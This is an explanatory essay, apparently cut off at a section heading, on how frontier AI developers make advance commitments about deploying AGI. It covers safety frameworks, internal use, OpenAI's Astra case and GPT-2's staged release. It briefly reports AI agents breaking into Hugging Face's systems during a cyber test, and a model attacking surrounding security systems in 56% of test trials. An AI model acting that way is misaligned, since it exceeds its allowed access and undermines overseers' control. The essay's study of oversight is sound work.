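# Advance commitments by frontier AI developers on how to deploy AGI, and the obstacles to them

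## What it means to commit in advance to a way of deploying AGI

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is an AI system that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. A handful of companies are trying to build one. An advance commitment is a public statement by such a company, made before the system exists, of who may use it, for what purposes, with which safeguards, and under what conditions no one may use it. The practice predates these companies' chatbots. In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI promised that if a safety-conscious rival got close to AGI first, it would stop competing with that rival and start helping it.

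Developers do not agree on what AGI is. In a 2023 statement of its plans, OpenAI defined it as systems that are "generally smarter than humans". *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), a report from the safety organisation Apollo Research, collected other developers' descriptions and the dates they gave. Google DeepMind wrote of AI "at least as capable as humans at most cognitive tasks" and thought it plausible by 2030. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, described AI smarter than almost everyone at almost everything, most likely arriving in 2026 or 2027. OpenAI expected AGI before 2029. Because some of these definitions set a higher bar than others, a promise that takes effect "when we reach AGI" could fall due years apart at two companies with equally good models, and each company would itself announce when it had reached AGI. The promises in developers' safety frameworks,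 the documents in which they publish thresholds and safeguards, avoid this problem by naming particular abilities instead.

### The choices after training

A deployment strategy is a plan for who may use a system, for what, in what order and under what conditions, including use inside the company. Karnofsky (2022), in *Nearcast-based deployment problem analysis*, defines the AI deployment problem as how and when to build and deploy powerful systems without knowing how safe they will be. This uncertainty makes the problem hard, because a company that knew whether its model was safe could more easily decide whether to sell it or withhold it.

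Suppose a developer has just trained a model far more capable than anything it sells. It can train the model further or start on the next one, or put that off, as Anthropic did in November 2026. It can use the model inside the company. It can give access to selected outsiders, as Anthropic did in 2026 with Claude Mythos through Project Glasswing. Within weeks, that model had found more than ten thousand serious flaws in widely used software. The developer can also release the model to anyone who pays.

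The developer can also hand the model to a government. Stix and colleagues allow that companies may one day merge with state projects, but a government can take over part of the decision without owning anything. In mid-2026 the United States used export controls to delay another Anthropic model, Claude Fable, and for a time kept OpenAI's GPT-5.6 from the public. Finally, the developer can hold the model back. A model that is held back can still be dangerous, because somebody could steal its weights, the numbers that make up a trained system, from the company's computers.

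Most strategies combine several of these and differ mainly in the order. The usual sequence runs from staff to selected partners to everyone. *Beware delaying public deployment*, a 2026 note from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, favours a different order for models that can nearly or fully automate AI research, with public release coming before their use for research inside the company. The reason to consider this order is what a model can do before its release.

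### Why use inside the company counts

*AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*, published by the nonprofit evaluator METR in January 2025, argues that AI models, unlike most products, can endanger the public before they are released. Thieves can steal an unreleased model, and employees can misuse it. Testing a car or a medicine before sale makes sense because the danger to the public mostly begins when the public gets it, but testing an AI model just before launch does little about theft.

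The model can also help build its successor. Staff use it to write training code, run experiments, generate training data and check other models. This speeds up development of the next model, which staff use in the same way, and the cycle may repeat before anyone outside the company has used any of these models. In the extreme case, called recursive self-improvement, models build more capable models without human involvement.

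Anthropic has published more about this than most. Its *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, reports that Claude models wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May, up from a low single-digit share before February 2025. In a poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent estimated producing about four times as much with Mythos as without any AI. Anthropic suspects that the true gain was somewhat lower, and people are poor judges of their own productivity, so the estimate is better evidence that output rose than of how much it rose. In September the company published *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which concedes that outsiders cannot currently see what happens inside those labs. The number that drew attention was the share of AI research and development that Claude "leads", which Anthropic put at 26%, as Campbell (2026)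 reported in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*.

From mid-August to late October 2026, Anthropic also gave METR internal data to analyse. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports METR's conclusion that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, and that much of the speed-up probably came from AI itself. METR was confident that growth in computing power did not explain it. The estimate is imprecise, with *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) giving METR's range as roughly 1.3 to 3 times, and it may hold only for well-specified tasks that a machine can grade. Readers also cannot retrace the reasoning, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the evaluators found most informative, as METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D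 Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses. Still, even the bottom of the range is a speed-up, and METR also judged that Anthropic's public risk report from August had understated the acceleration.

Anthropic's staff had access to Claude Mythos from 24 February 2026, and the public still did not have access four months later. A deployment commitment that covered only public release would not have applied during those four months, even though a model may most influence what comes next during such a period.

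Stix and colleagues define internal deployment as making a system available only to the organisation that developed it. Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, deliberately reject that definition. They count any model that does privileged work inside the lab, such as AI research, training-data generation or safety testing, whether or not customers can use it too. The wider definition is better for commitments, because under the narrow one a rule about internal use would stop applying on the day of release, even if the model continued doing the same research inside the lab. Internal deployment here therefore means any use of a model by the developer's own staff and systems, often but not always before public release.

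Regulation has begun to cover how developers use their own models internally. California's SB 53 requires developers to assess catastrophic risk from internal use and send the state quarterly summaries, and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks them to describe how a model has been used to develop other models. Charnock and colleagues point out that neither specifies what information about internal use a developer must disclose.

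### Forecasts, intentions and commitments

Developers often publish statements about their future conduct that sound like promises but are weaker. Three invented examples show the difference.

In a forecast, a developer says what it thinks will happen, for example, "We expect to offer our next model to hospitals first, and to everyone by summer." If summer passes without a release, the developer has guessed wrong but has not broken a promise.

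A statement of intent describes what the developer means to do, such as "We will hold the model back if it proves too dangerous." It is firm enough that an employee could quote it back at a meeting, but it doesn't specify how dangerous is too dangerous or who decides.

A commitment specifies an action, the trigger that requires it, and who judges whether the trigger has occurred. For example, a developer might say, "If the national testing institute finds that our model can do a month of AI research unaided, we will stop using it for any work on its successor until the institute has approved our safeguards." An outsider can tell whether the developer has kept this commitment.

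Real statements are often closer to the hospital and the "too dangerous" examples than to the testing institute. Anthropic wrote in June 2026 that, given a way to verify what rivals were doing, "we expect that we would slow down or temporarily pause" if other developers near the frontier did so too. The condition is demanding, and even if it were met, Anthropic states only what it expects to do. OpenAI wrote in 2023 that the balance between the benefits and harms of deployment could shift, "in which case we would significantly change our plans around continuous deployment". This states an intention, but it doesn't specify who would assess the balance, and the change of plans could be almost anything. Amodei (2026) is blunter in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, expressing a belief that it is possible to build AI safely and adding that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop".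 The action is clear, but the trigger is a change of mind at Anthropic, and Anthropic itself judges whether that has happened.

A safety document's length also doesn't show whether it commits a developer to a way of deploying AGI. Google DeepMind's April 2025 safety paper is 145 pages long, but according to Axios' *It's time to start preparing for AGI, Google says*, it is meant to open a discussion and doesn't lay out a detailed procedure.

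Staying general is not necessarily evasive. OpenAI said it did so because most expert predictions about AI had been wrong, which made "planning in a vacuum very difficult". A company that does not know what its model will be like may honestly have only an intention to offer, but it should not get the credit due to a commitment.

In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested that labs adopt common limits on measured capability. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) describes the idea as a commitment by each lab not to cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a particular milestone. This proposal has the right form for an advance commitment because it includes a trigger, a required action, and a condition that ends the requirement.

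### What a full commitment has to specify

Anthropic wrote that a credible pause must specify "what triggers it, what lifts it, and who adjudicates". A deployment commitment that a company makes alone needs six parts: those three, what the company will do, what would excuse it from doing so, and what it stands to lose if it breaks the commitment. The company has to spell out what it will do because, while everyone knows what it means to stop, promises about deployment can take many forms.

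- The trigger is the event that brings the promise into force. It has to be something people can observe, and it has to track the danger. One measure in Pachocki's proposal is pretraining loss, which reflects how well a model predicts text after the first stage of its training. Kaplan notes that it does not depend on the second stage, reinforcement learning, where models learn to write code and solve scientific problems. A lab could thus make a model much more useful for research without moving that number at all.
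- The action is what the developer must then do or stop doing. "We will not release it" leaves staff free to use the model, and "we will not use it" leaves the company free to go on training it.
- The judge decides whether the trigger has occurred and whether the developer has done enough. This could be the chief executive, the board, an outside evaluator or a public agency. Whoever it is needs access to the evidence.
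- The duration is how long the obligation lasts. It can run to a date or until someone shows that a safeguard works, and a condition that nobody can meet amounts to a permanent ban.
- The exceptions are the circumstances that release the developer: a rival's launch, say, or a government order, or an attack that only the new model could fend off. The power to rewrite the promise belongs here too, because a company that may amend its commitment whenever it likes has an exception for everything.
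- The cost of breaking it is what the developer loses if it goes ahead anyway. That might be money, a licence, a court case, some of its staff, or only a bad week in the press.

The invented promise about the testing institute handles the first four parts well but doesn't address the last two. Suppose the institute reports that the model has passed the mark, and the developer takes it off research. Six weeks later a rival launches something better, and the developer puts its model back to work, explaining that nobody could have foreseen the situation. The developer has plainly broken the promise as written, but the promise sets no penalty, and the developer will say everybody understood that it had limits.

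A developer could complete its promise by stating that a rival's launch is no excuse for breaking it and that it will pay two billion dollars if it does, but very few boards would sign that. Each term the developer specifies makes the promise more believable, but also leaves the developer worse off if it has misjudged the future.

### The companies that would have to promise

The three most important developers in December 2026 are Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. On 19 November, Anthropic became the first major AI lab to go public. It raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026), and was worth about $1.75 trillion after the first day's trading, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, is still private. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s IPO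 and Private Placement Generate $119.5 Billion* (2026) puts its latest valuation target, after a reduction, at $1.25 trillion. You and Bye (2026), in *An update on AI’s most important number*, found that OpenAI's annualised revenue rose from $13 billion to over $40 billion in the year to August. For Anthropic, Willison (2026), in *Anthropic’s best AI model struggles to attract users as cheaper tools thrive*, cites a Financial Times figure of $65 billion for July. Google DeepMind belongs to Alphabet, Google's parent company, and does not have to find its own investors. Meta, SpaceX (which absorbed Elon Musk's xAI) and Chinese companies such as DeepSeek also train models near the frontier. So a promise to hold back a finished model now puts very large sums at risk. At Anthropic, some of that money belongs to public shareholders, although the company is a public benefit corporation, whose directors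 may weigh a stated public purpose against profit.

### Four positions

Views on what these companies should promise fall roughly into four groups. Some people want developers to set thresholds and safeguards before the model exists, because a company with a finished product will find reasons to release it. Others think nobody can foresee enough to do that, so developers should release a series of increasingly powerful models and decide as they learn from them. A third group thinks a developer should hold back only when its rivals verifiably do the same, since a company that stops alone mostly gives away its lead. The rest think governments and the public should decide instead of the companies.

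## The case for fixing thresholds and safeguards beforehand

People who want developers to write their rules early argue that a company can learn within days that its newest model has a dangerous ability, while the defences against that ability may take years to build. Holden Karnofsky makes this case in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). Karnofsky calls preparing for models that don't exist yet "an inherently difficult exercise", but perhaps a necessary one if dangerous abilities could arrive quickly and safeguards would take longer.

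An if-then commitment is a promise that if a model has a certain capability, the developer will have certain safeguards in place, and will delay deployment or development until they are. Karnofsky calls the capability a tripwire. His example is a model that can coach a novice through making a weapon of mass destruction. A developer could offer such a model only in settings where a determined user would reliably fail to get that help, and could store it only where terrorists would be highly unlikely to steal the weights. A developer that could not do both should not deploy the model or even keep it.

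Karnofsky worked on this idea in 2023 with the evaluator METR, and Anthropic published the first such policy that September. The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* listed the same elements for companies to adopt: thresholds set in advance, specific safeguards for each, and readiness to pause if the safeguards are missing. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish such policies.

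### Reasons to decide early

Karnofsky's most practical argument is that people can agree on an if-then commitment while disagreeing about how close the danger is. Suppose one director thinks a model will be able to help build weapons next year and another thinks no model ever will. They would disagree about whether to slow down now, but both could sign a commitment that applies only if the ability appears. The first director expects it to produce strong safeguards soon, and the second expects it to require little more than some testing.

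The commitment also helps people inside the company decide what to work on. If a developer expects to reach a tripwire in two years, its security team has two years to get ready, and its testers know what to look for. Anthropic reported that its security and safety teams had to "greatly ramp up hiring" to have a reasonable chance of being ready for the next level of its policy. Karnofsky hopes for a "race to the top", in which companies compete on safeguards because they can't release models without them. This depends on companies believing they will have to stop if the safeguards aren't ready, which is hard to ensure with a voluntary promise. Karnofsky doesn't expect voluntary promises to hold companies back from large commercial opportunities for long, and he treats such promises as prototypes for regulation.

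Another argument for setting rules early is that it makes them fairer. Before a company knows whether it or a rival will cross a threshold first, it doesn't know whom a strict rule will hold back. It therefore has some reason to choose a rule it could accept either way, just as someone cutting a cake without knowing who will get which slice has a reason to cut evenly. This argument is weaker for AI because companies can partly predict their positions. Those that wrote thresholds in 2023 already knew they would be selling models, and the leading ones could guess that they would still be near the front. A company that writes rules early isn't yet tempted to weaken them to release a finished product, but it still has a general interest in weak rules.

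*Retroactive If-Then Commitments*, a post on the forum LessWrong, applies the same reasoning to the past. It suggests that if people had written commitments in 2020, they would have promised a pause once AI showed apparently deceptive or misaligned behaviour. Models have since done this or come close, so the post concludes that companies should pause now. But an imaginary promise has no wording, so a critic can always choose a trigger that has already been met, and a company can always answer that it would have chosen a different one. Avoiding this dispute is a good reason to write real commitments in advance.

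Deciding early also leaves time to consult outsiders. A biologist can spend months disputing where a weapons threshold should sit, and a public testing institute can try to build a test for it. Neither can do much in the week when a company discovers what its model can do. By then the decision belongs to the people who know the model exists. They will be few, because companies hide unreleased systems from rivals and thieves, and most will have money or years of work at stake. A written rule leaves the decision with them, but it gives a worried employee or board member a commitment to hold them to.

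Specialists accepted much of this before any company had published a framework. In 2023 the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation, asked 92 experts from AI companies, universities and civil society how far they agreed with fifty statements about what AGI developers should do. Schuett, Dreksler, Anderljung and colleagues reported the 51 replies in *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (2023). On average, respondents agreed with all fifty statements, including that developers should deploy powerful models in stages, starting with few users and applications, and that they should pause development if they detected sufficiently dangerous capabilities. But agreeing committed nobody to anything, GovAI chose whom to ask, and more than two in five didn't answer. The statement on pausing also didn't specify how dangerous a capability had to be, which the later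 frameworks tried to define.

### How a safety framework works

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) makes a good example, because OpenAI has since had to use it on a model that reached its highest level.

The first step is to choose thresholds. OpenAI tracks an ability if it could plausibly lead to severe harm, which it defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. The ability must also be measurable, and the harm must be one that existing tools can't cause and that is either immediate or irreversible. Three areas qualify: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Each has two thresholds, High and Critical. A model is High if it makes a known kind of severe harm significantly more likely, and Critical if it makes possible a new kind with no ready precedent. In cybersecurity, a model is High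 if, for example, it can automate whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. It is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened, real-world critical systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target given only a general goal.

The next step is to evaluate the model, which is hard. In the ideal experiment Karnofsky describes for the weapons tripwire, determined novices would get basic equipment and the model, and testers would see whether they succeed more often than a control group without the model. Nobody can run this experiment, because success would mean making and releasing a weapon. Developers use substitutes, such as laboratory tasks with a harmless material or, more often, exam questions. OpenAI runs automated tests and sets in advance the score that would suggest a model may have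 crossed a threshold. When the scores are not enough, it adds deeper studies with human experts. It tests a version of the model that almost never refuses, since an attacker may find a way around refusals. It also treats every result as a lower bound on the model's abilities, because people may later find ways to get more out of the same model.

A safety margin makes up for some of this uncertainty. Most tests are easier than the real task, so failing one is reassuring, but passing one shows only that the model might be close to the tripwire. Karnofsky suggests requiring the safeguards once a model passes such a test, while the tripwire is still some way off. Whether any test can measure a model's capabilities that precisely is a separate dispute.

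The developer then has to show that its safeguards work. OpenAI's staff write a report listing the ways that a malicious user, or the model acting on its own against its developer's intentions, could cause severe harm. For each, they name a safeguard, a way to measure it, and a result that would count as good enough. They also estimate the remaining risk.

Sign-off stays inside OpenAI. A group of senior staff, the Safety Advisory Group, reads the reports and makes a recommendation, which OpenAI's leadership can accept or reject. A committee of the board oversees the process. Any employee may ask for a summary of the test results or report a suspected breach. This process depends on people with the time and standing to do the work. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) describes a dispute over whether OpenAI still had such people. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded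 its preparedness team in July 2026, and OpenAI replied that the team remained.

OpenAI says it will not release a High model until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. At Critical, it must also "halt further development", but only until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. The framework separately requires those safeguards to be sufficient during development. OpenAI also reserves the right to relax its safeguards, under certain conditions, if a rival releases an equally dangerous model without comparable safeguards.

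### Where the three leading developers differ

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compared the policies of twelve companies. Nine had conditions for halting deployment, and eight had conditions for halting development. Amazon, xAI and the South Korean company Naver covered only deployment, so their policies allowed them to keep training a model they had judged too dangerous to deploy. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had conditions for both in December 2025.

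Anthropic's first policy fixed capability levels and the safeguards each required, as GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains, but the company has since changed course. In February 2026 it withdrew its commitment to pause training if a model's capabilities outran the company's ability to control them, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July, relies on a roadmap of safety goals and published risk reports, alongside recommendations for the whole industry. Since April the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, has been able to request outside review of those reports and has had to approve the reviewers Anthropic selects.

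Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, identifies flexibility as the new policy's basic design principle. That flexibility gives up much of what Karnofsky wanted from an if-then commitment. A risk report can show outsiders how Anthropic reasoned, but they can't check that reasoning against a threshold Anthropic set earlier. GovAI still thought it better, on balance, for a company to be honest about its constraints than to retain commitments it would not follow in practice.

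Google DeepMind's framework sets "critical capability levels" for misuse, AI research and misalignment, meaning a model that acts against its developer's intentions. Karnofsky noted in 2024 that Google, unlike the other two, had not said which safeguards belonged to which level. Google had promised that if a model reached a warning level too soon, it would pause deployment or development "or implement additional protocols". More precise testing could count as an additional protocol, so the promise did not require a pause. Version 3.0, released in September 2025, extended Google DeepMind's reviews of safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a stated use) to some large-scale internal deployments.

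| Developer | Training | Internal use | Release |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2025 framework | Tight security at High; halt at Critical until it has specified adequate safeguards | At High in cybersecurity, safeguards against misaligned behaviour before large-scale use | At High or Critical, safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk |
| Anthropic, version 3.4 | Safety goals and risk reports; no longer the earlier promise to pause | Risk reports | Risk reports, some with outside review |
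| Google DeepMind, version 3.0 | Conditions for putting development on hold | Safety case review for large-scale use of models at advanced AI-research levels | Safety case review once a model reaches a critical level |

OpenAI's rules are the most specific about when work must stop. They are less thorough about use inside the company, where the requirement in the table applies to only one of the three areas, cybersecurity. OpenAI wrote a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, in 2026 to comply with new laws. It covers models that OpenAI has deployed externally, and internal use only in some cases, where a model might get around human oversight.

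### The Astra case

In August 2026 OpenAI had to apply its highest threshold for the first time, to a model called Astra. The company was already dealing with an accident in which OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. Astra was not involved. Chief scientist Jakub Pachocki told reporters that OpenAI had not been monitoring the model that was, because it had underestimated what that model could do. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) quotes him as saying, "For AI, you should expect the unexpected."

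On the night of 6 August, after a few days of tests, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out that Astra was Critical in cybersecurity. It announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). It paused only the internal activities that did not yet meet a new, stricter set of security controls, and extended its monitoring to every use of Astra as an agent, including in training and evaluation. It also told the White House that it planned to delay the release, which a White House official described to Axios as voluntary.

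Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed that the company had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and that its largest planned run was still on hold. Some Astra training met the new requirements and continued, while a significant number of other jobs waited. The new monitoring used roughly a fifth as much computing power as the work it covered. OpenAI also said it would revise the Preparedness Framework. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) noted that OpenAI had never before paused any part of its AI development over safety.

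OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August. On 1 September, it declared in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra had reached the Critical threshold. Astra had scored 100% on a public test of turning known flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that the model had seen the answers in training, so it built another test from 20 newer flaws. During that test, Astra found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. Experts then had it attack a hardened browser and a hardened operating system, and it succeeded against both.

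In the same post, OpenAI announced that the safeguards were good enough for release. Astra refused 91.5% of requests in OpenAI's set of attempts to trick a model into forbidden cyber work, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In tests that tempted models to attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving a very hard task, Sol tried this 56% of the time and Astra never did. OpenAI would offer Astra's most advanced cyber abilities first to a small group of testers, then to more people doing defensive work. Everyone else would get the model "soon", with safeguards that might interrupt legitimate work, as Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported. By October, people outside the company were using it under the name GPT-6 Astra.

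The written rule clearly helped. OpenAI published its definition of Critical in April 2025, almost sixteen months before needing it, and applied the same two conditions in August and September. It could not have lowered the threshold when Astra came near it without everyone noticing. The rule also applied before release, so OpenAI had to face the awkward questions while still training the model.

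But OpenAI had not written the hardest part, the standard for safeguarding a Critical model. In 2025 it had said that it expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical, and it had still not done so when Astra arrived. In the 25 days between the first announcement and the designation, staff had to work out security controls for a model that already existed, and decide which jobs could continue, when the large run could restart and who should get the strongest tools. Outsiders had less than four weeks to comment on these measures, compared with more than a year for the definition of danger.

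The two-week pause in training may have been caused more by the Hugging Face incident, an accident outside the framework's thresholds, than by the Critical threshold. Fortune connected the pause to OpenAI's commitment to stop at Critical, and reported the company's statement that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". But OpenAI later dated the pause from the incident, and said it was meant to harden the systems in which it trains models.

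The promise to halt development also never faced a clear test, because OpenAI never publicly called a model Critical while calling its safeguards inadequate. In August it said only that it could not rule out Critical. By the time it said that Astra was Critical, it also said that the safeguards were sufficient, and the large run had resumed four days earlier. OpenAI may have used the margin as intended, acting on a warning and finishing the safeguards before the formal finding, or it may have been trying to avoid triggering its own rule. The public record fits both explanations, although the delays and their cost suggest that OpenAI took the warning seriously.

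The decision to release Astra rested on judgement too. Under OpenAI's original 2023 framework, as Karnofsky describes it, the company could deploy only models that scored "medium" or below once safeguards were in place. The 2025 version replaced that scale with the test of whether safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. OpenAI published Astra's refusal rate of 91.5% but did not say what rate would have been too low. Without that number, outsiders can see that Astra was better protected than Sol but can't check whether it met the standard.

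OpenAI has since added some of the missing rules, most of which would have been useful in July. One of the August rules is a small if-then commitment. If the monitoring system flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. In late September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to document safety before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, though OpenAI was still writing the framework to put this into practice. In November, its *Managing frontier AI risk* set out separate protections for research, internal deployment and release.

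### What the frameworks leave out

These documents are mostly lists of hazards rather than plans for AGI. OpenAI's framework comes closest to addressing AGI in its section on self-improvement. A model counts as High if, compared with 2024, its effect is like giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career research engineer as an assistant. The only specific requirement at that level is better security. A model counts as Critical if it is a superhuman research scientist, or if it lets OpenAI make a model generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time this took in 2024 and sustain that pace for several months. OpenAI must then halt development until it has specified adequate safeguards.

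Suppose OpenAI's framework specifies the necessary safeguards, the safeguards work, and OpenAI has a model that most people would call AGI. The framework would permit OpenAI to continue, but it doesn't specify whether OpenAI should use the model to develop a successor, sell it to everyone, lend it to a government or reserve it for medical research. It lists restricting access to trusted users as one possible safeguard, but doesn't define who those users would be. OpenAI sensibly offered Astra's strongest cyber abilities to testers first and other defenders later, but it decided on that order only once it had the model.

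Defenders of if-then commitments can reply that the narrowness is deliberate, since it spares developers the argument over what AGI is. Some safeguards also protect against dangers that nobody has listed. For example, securing a model's weights against theft helps whatever the model turns out to be able to do. Karnofsky also never offered the method as a complete plan. He writes that it suits disasters that developers can prevent, but may fit poorly where harm builds up through many smaller incidents, which people may do better to notice and respond to as they happen. The follow-up, *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (Karnofsky, 2024), proposes six capabilities that could deserve commitments, which improves the list of hazards but still limits the method to hazards on a list.

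If-then commitments can also cover how a developer uses its models, not only hazards. For instance, a developer could promise that if a model can do the work of its research staff, the company will use the model for the first ninety days only to test safeguards and repair other people's software. The company would then have to decide what AGI should be used for before knowing what it will be like. People who favour releasing models step by step doubt that anyone can make that decision well so early.

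## The case for releasing step by step and deciding along the way

OpenAI, the main advocate of deciding along the way, argues that nobody knows enough beforehand to write a detailed plan for AGI. In its 2023 statement *Planning for AGI and beyond*, OpenAI listed questions facing society, such as what AI systems may do and how to deal with lost jobs, and wrote that the best answers "will depend on the path the technology takes". A company that wrote down its answers now would have to guess that path. If it guessed wrong, it would have to carry out a plan that no longer made sense, or drop it and then struggle to get anyone to believe the next one.

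OpenAI's alternative is iterative deployment, releasing a series of ever more capable models so that the developer and society learn from each. OpenAI says it wants fewer situations in which there is only "one shot to get it right". Suppose a company could get from a model that drafts letters to one that runs a business either in one jump, after five years of secret work, or in ten releases six months apart. With ten releases, customers would find many of the faults while the model could still do little damage, and the company could fix them before the next release. Legislators, schools and employers would have to adjust to six months of progress at a time instead of five years' worth.

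OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* (2025) compares this with how the internet became safe enough to do business on. That took encryption, standards, monitoring systems and emergency response teams, rather than any single company or policy. Together they reduced the risk to a level society could live with, but didn't eliminate it. Probably no one could have designed them all before the internet existed.

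In *Our principles* (2026), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, lists five principles for the company: democratization, empowerment, universal prosperity, resilience and adaptability. He places iterative deployment under resilience and adds that OpenAI also has to make the systems themselves safe. The democratization principle gives another reason for wide release, since a few companies might otherwise keep superintelligence, and the power it brings, to themselves. Desmarais (2026), in *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here’s what’s changing*, quotes a blog post in which Altman compared AGI to a "ring of power" and said the only solution was to share the technology so that nobody has the ring.

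According to The Decoder, the five principles also serve to justify OpenAI's business decisions. A company that sells access to its models does benefit from an argument for releasing them often. But people without that financial interest also doubt that anyone can plan far ahead. After a surprise in cryptography, Mowshowitz (2026) warned in *AI #197* that AI would gain abilities people had not considered, and that anyone with a fixed list of what AI will do is reasoning from a bad premise.

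Anthropic made a similar argument about laws. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, from June 2026, Amodei cites the Collingridge dilemma, the observation that people often can't tell what a technology will do until it is too late to manage it easily. In 2023 and 2024, Anthropic expected serious dangers but didn't know what form they would take or how to test for them. Amodei argues that detailed laws written then might have burdened companies while missing the worst risks, so Anthropic supported rules requiring developers to disclose what they were doing. Amodei treated this period of learning as a temporary stage on the way to firm rules, and by mid-2026 thought the dangers were clear enough for binding tests.

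Uncertainty about what AGI will be like is a stronger reason not to commit to a plan for using it than not to commit to a danger threshold. A company would have to know what AGI will be good at to decide in 2026 which industries should get it first, but it can promise not to release a model that can help a novice build a biological weapon knowing only that this would be bad. A developer that can't foresee what its model will do also has reason to begin with a few users it can watch, because releasing the model to everybody is a risky way to find out.

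### Staged release and iterative deployment

In a staged release, the developer gives access to one model in steps, starting with a few users or weaker versions and ending with everyone. Iterative deployment concerns the whole series of models. A company could do either without the other. It could release ten models in five years and give each to everyone on the first day, or spend those five years slowly widening access to a single model.

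Staged release lets a developer discover that a model is dangerous while only a few people have it. Iterative deployment keeps each model from being too great a surprise after the last, but it doesn't by itself stop a dangerous one from reaching millions of people at once. A developer can withdraw a model that it runs on its own computers by cutting users off, but it can't take back weights it has published.

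### GPT-2

OpenAI first tried staged release in 2019 with GPT-2, a model that could do very little by current standards. It was trained to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of internet text and could write several coherent paragraphs on a subject. OpenAI announced the model in February but published only a small version, citing "our concerns about malicious applications of the technology" (ADTmag, *OpenAI Releases Update of GPT-2 Unsupervised Language Model*, 2019). According to MIT Technology Review, some AI researchers thought this was a smart precaution, while others thought it was a publicity stunt. OpenAI did not adopt the plan to release larger versions in stages until May, when it revised its decision to withhold the full model.

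The sizes below are in parameters, the adjustable numbers in a model. The scores come from a Cornell University survey in which people rated how credible they found each version's text.

| Release in 2019 | Parameters | Credibility out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | not reported |
| May | 355 million | 6.07 |
| August | 774 million | 6.72 |
| November | 1.5 billion | 6.91 |

OpenAI let outsiders study the model between releases. Cornell worked on disinformation, the Middlebury Institute on use by extremists, the University of Oregon on bias, and the University of Texas at Austin on whether software could recognise the model's writing. In August, OpenAI said that it planned to release the full model within a few months, but that misuse of the 774-million-parameter version or a partner's findings could change this. It was a modest but useful advance commitment, with a next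 step, a rough date and two things that could change the plan.

When OpenAI released the full GPT-2 model in November 2019, it reported no strong evidence of misuse, though it conceded that it could not know of every threat. It also noted that people found the full model's text only slightly more credible than that of the version released in August. But Middlebury had shown that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to produce propaganda for four different ideologies. OpenAI's detector recognised about 95% of the full model's text, which OpenAI considered too low for the detector to be used alone. In August it had estimated that a detector in real use would probably need to be at least 99.9% accurate.

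By then, though, withholding the model would have achieved little. By August, OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and the chip company Nvidia had trained a model more than five times as large. OpenAI said it finished the staged release partly to give other developers a complete example to learn from.

OpenAI concluded in 2019 that staged release, combined with sharing models with research partners, would probably be a foundation of responsible publication. By 2026, Altman was calling the original worry about GPT-2 "misplaced", but he credited it with leading OpenAI to iterative deployment. The GPT-2 release shows that a developer can publish a model in steps, have outsiders study it between steps and follow the schedule. It isn't evidence that staging prevents harm, because the full model would probably have done little harm even if OpenAI had released it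 in February 2019.

It also shows how a developer can miss a danger that builds up gradually. OpenAI compared the credibility of the full model's output with that of the version it had already released, and found the difference of 0.19 points reassuring. A developer that makes only this comparison could approve twenty small increases in a row without ever asking whether the total is acceptable. A threshold set in advance gives it a fixed standard for each model.

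### Claude Mythos Preview

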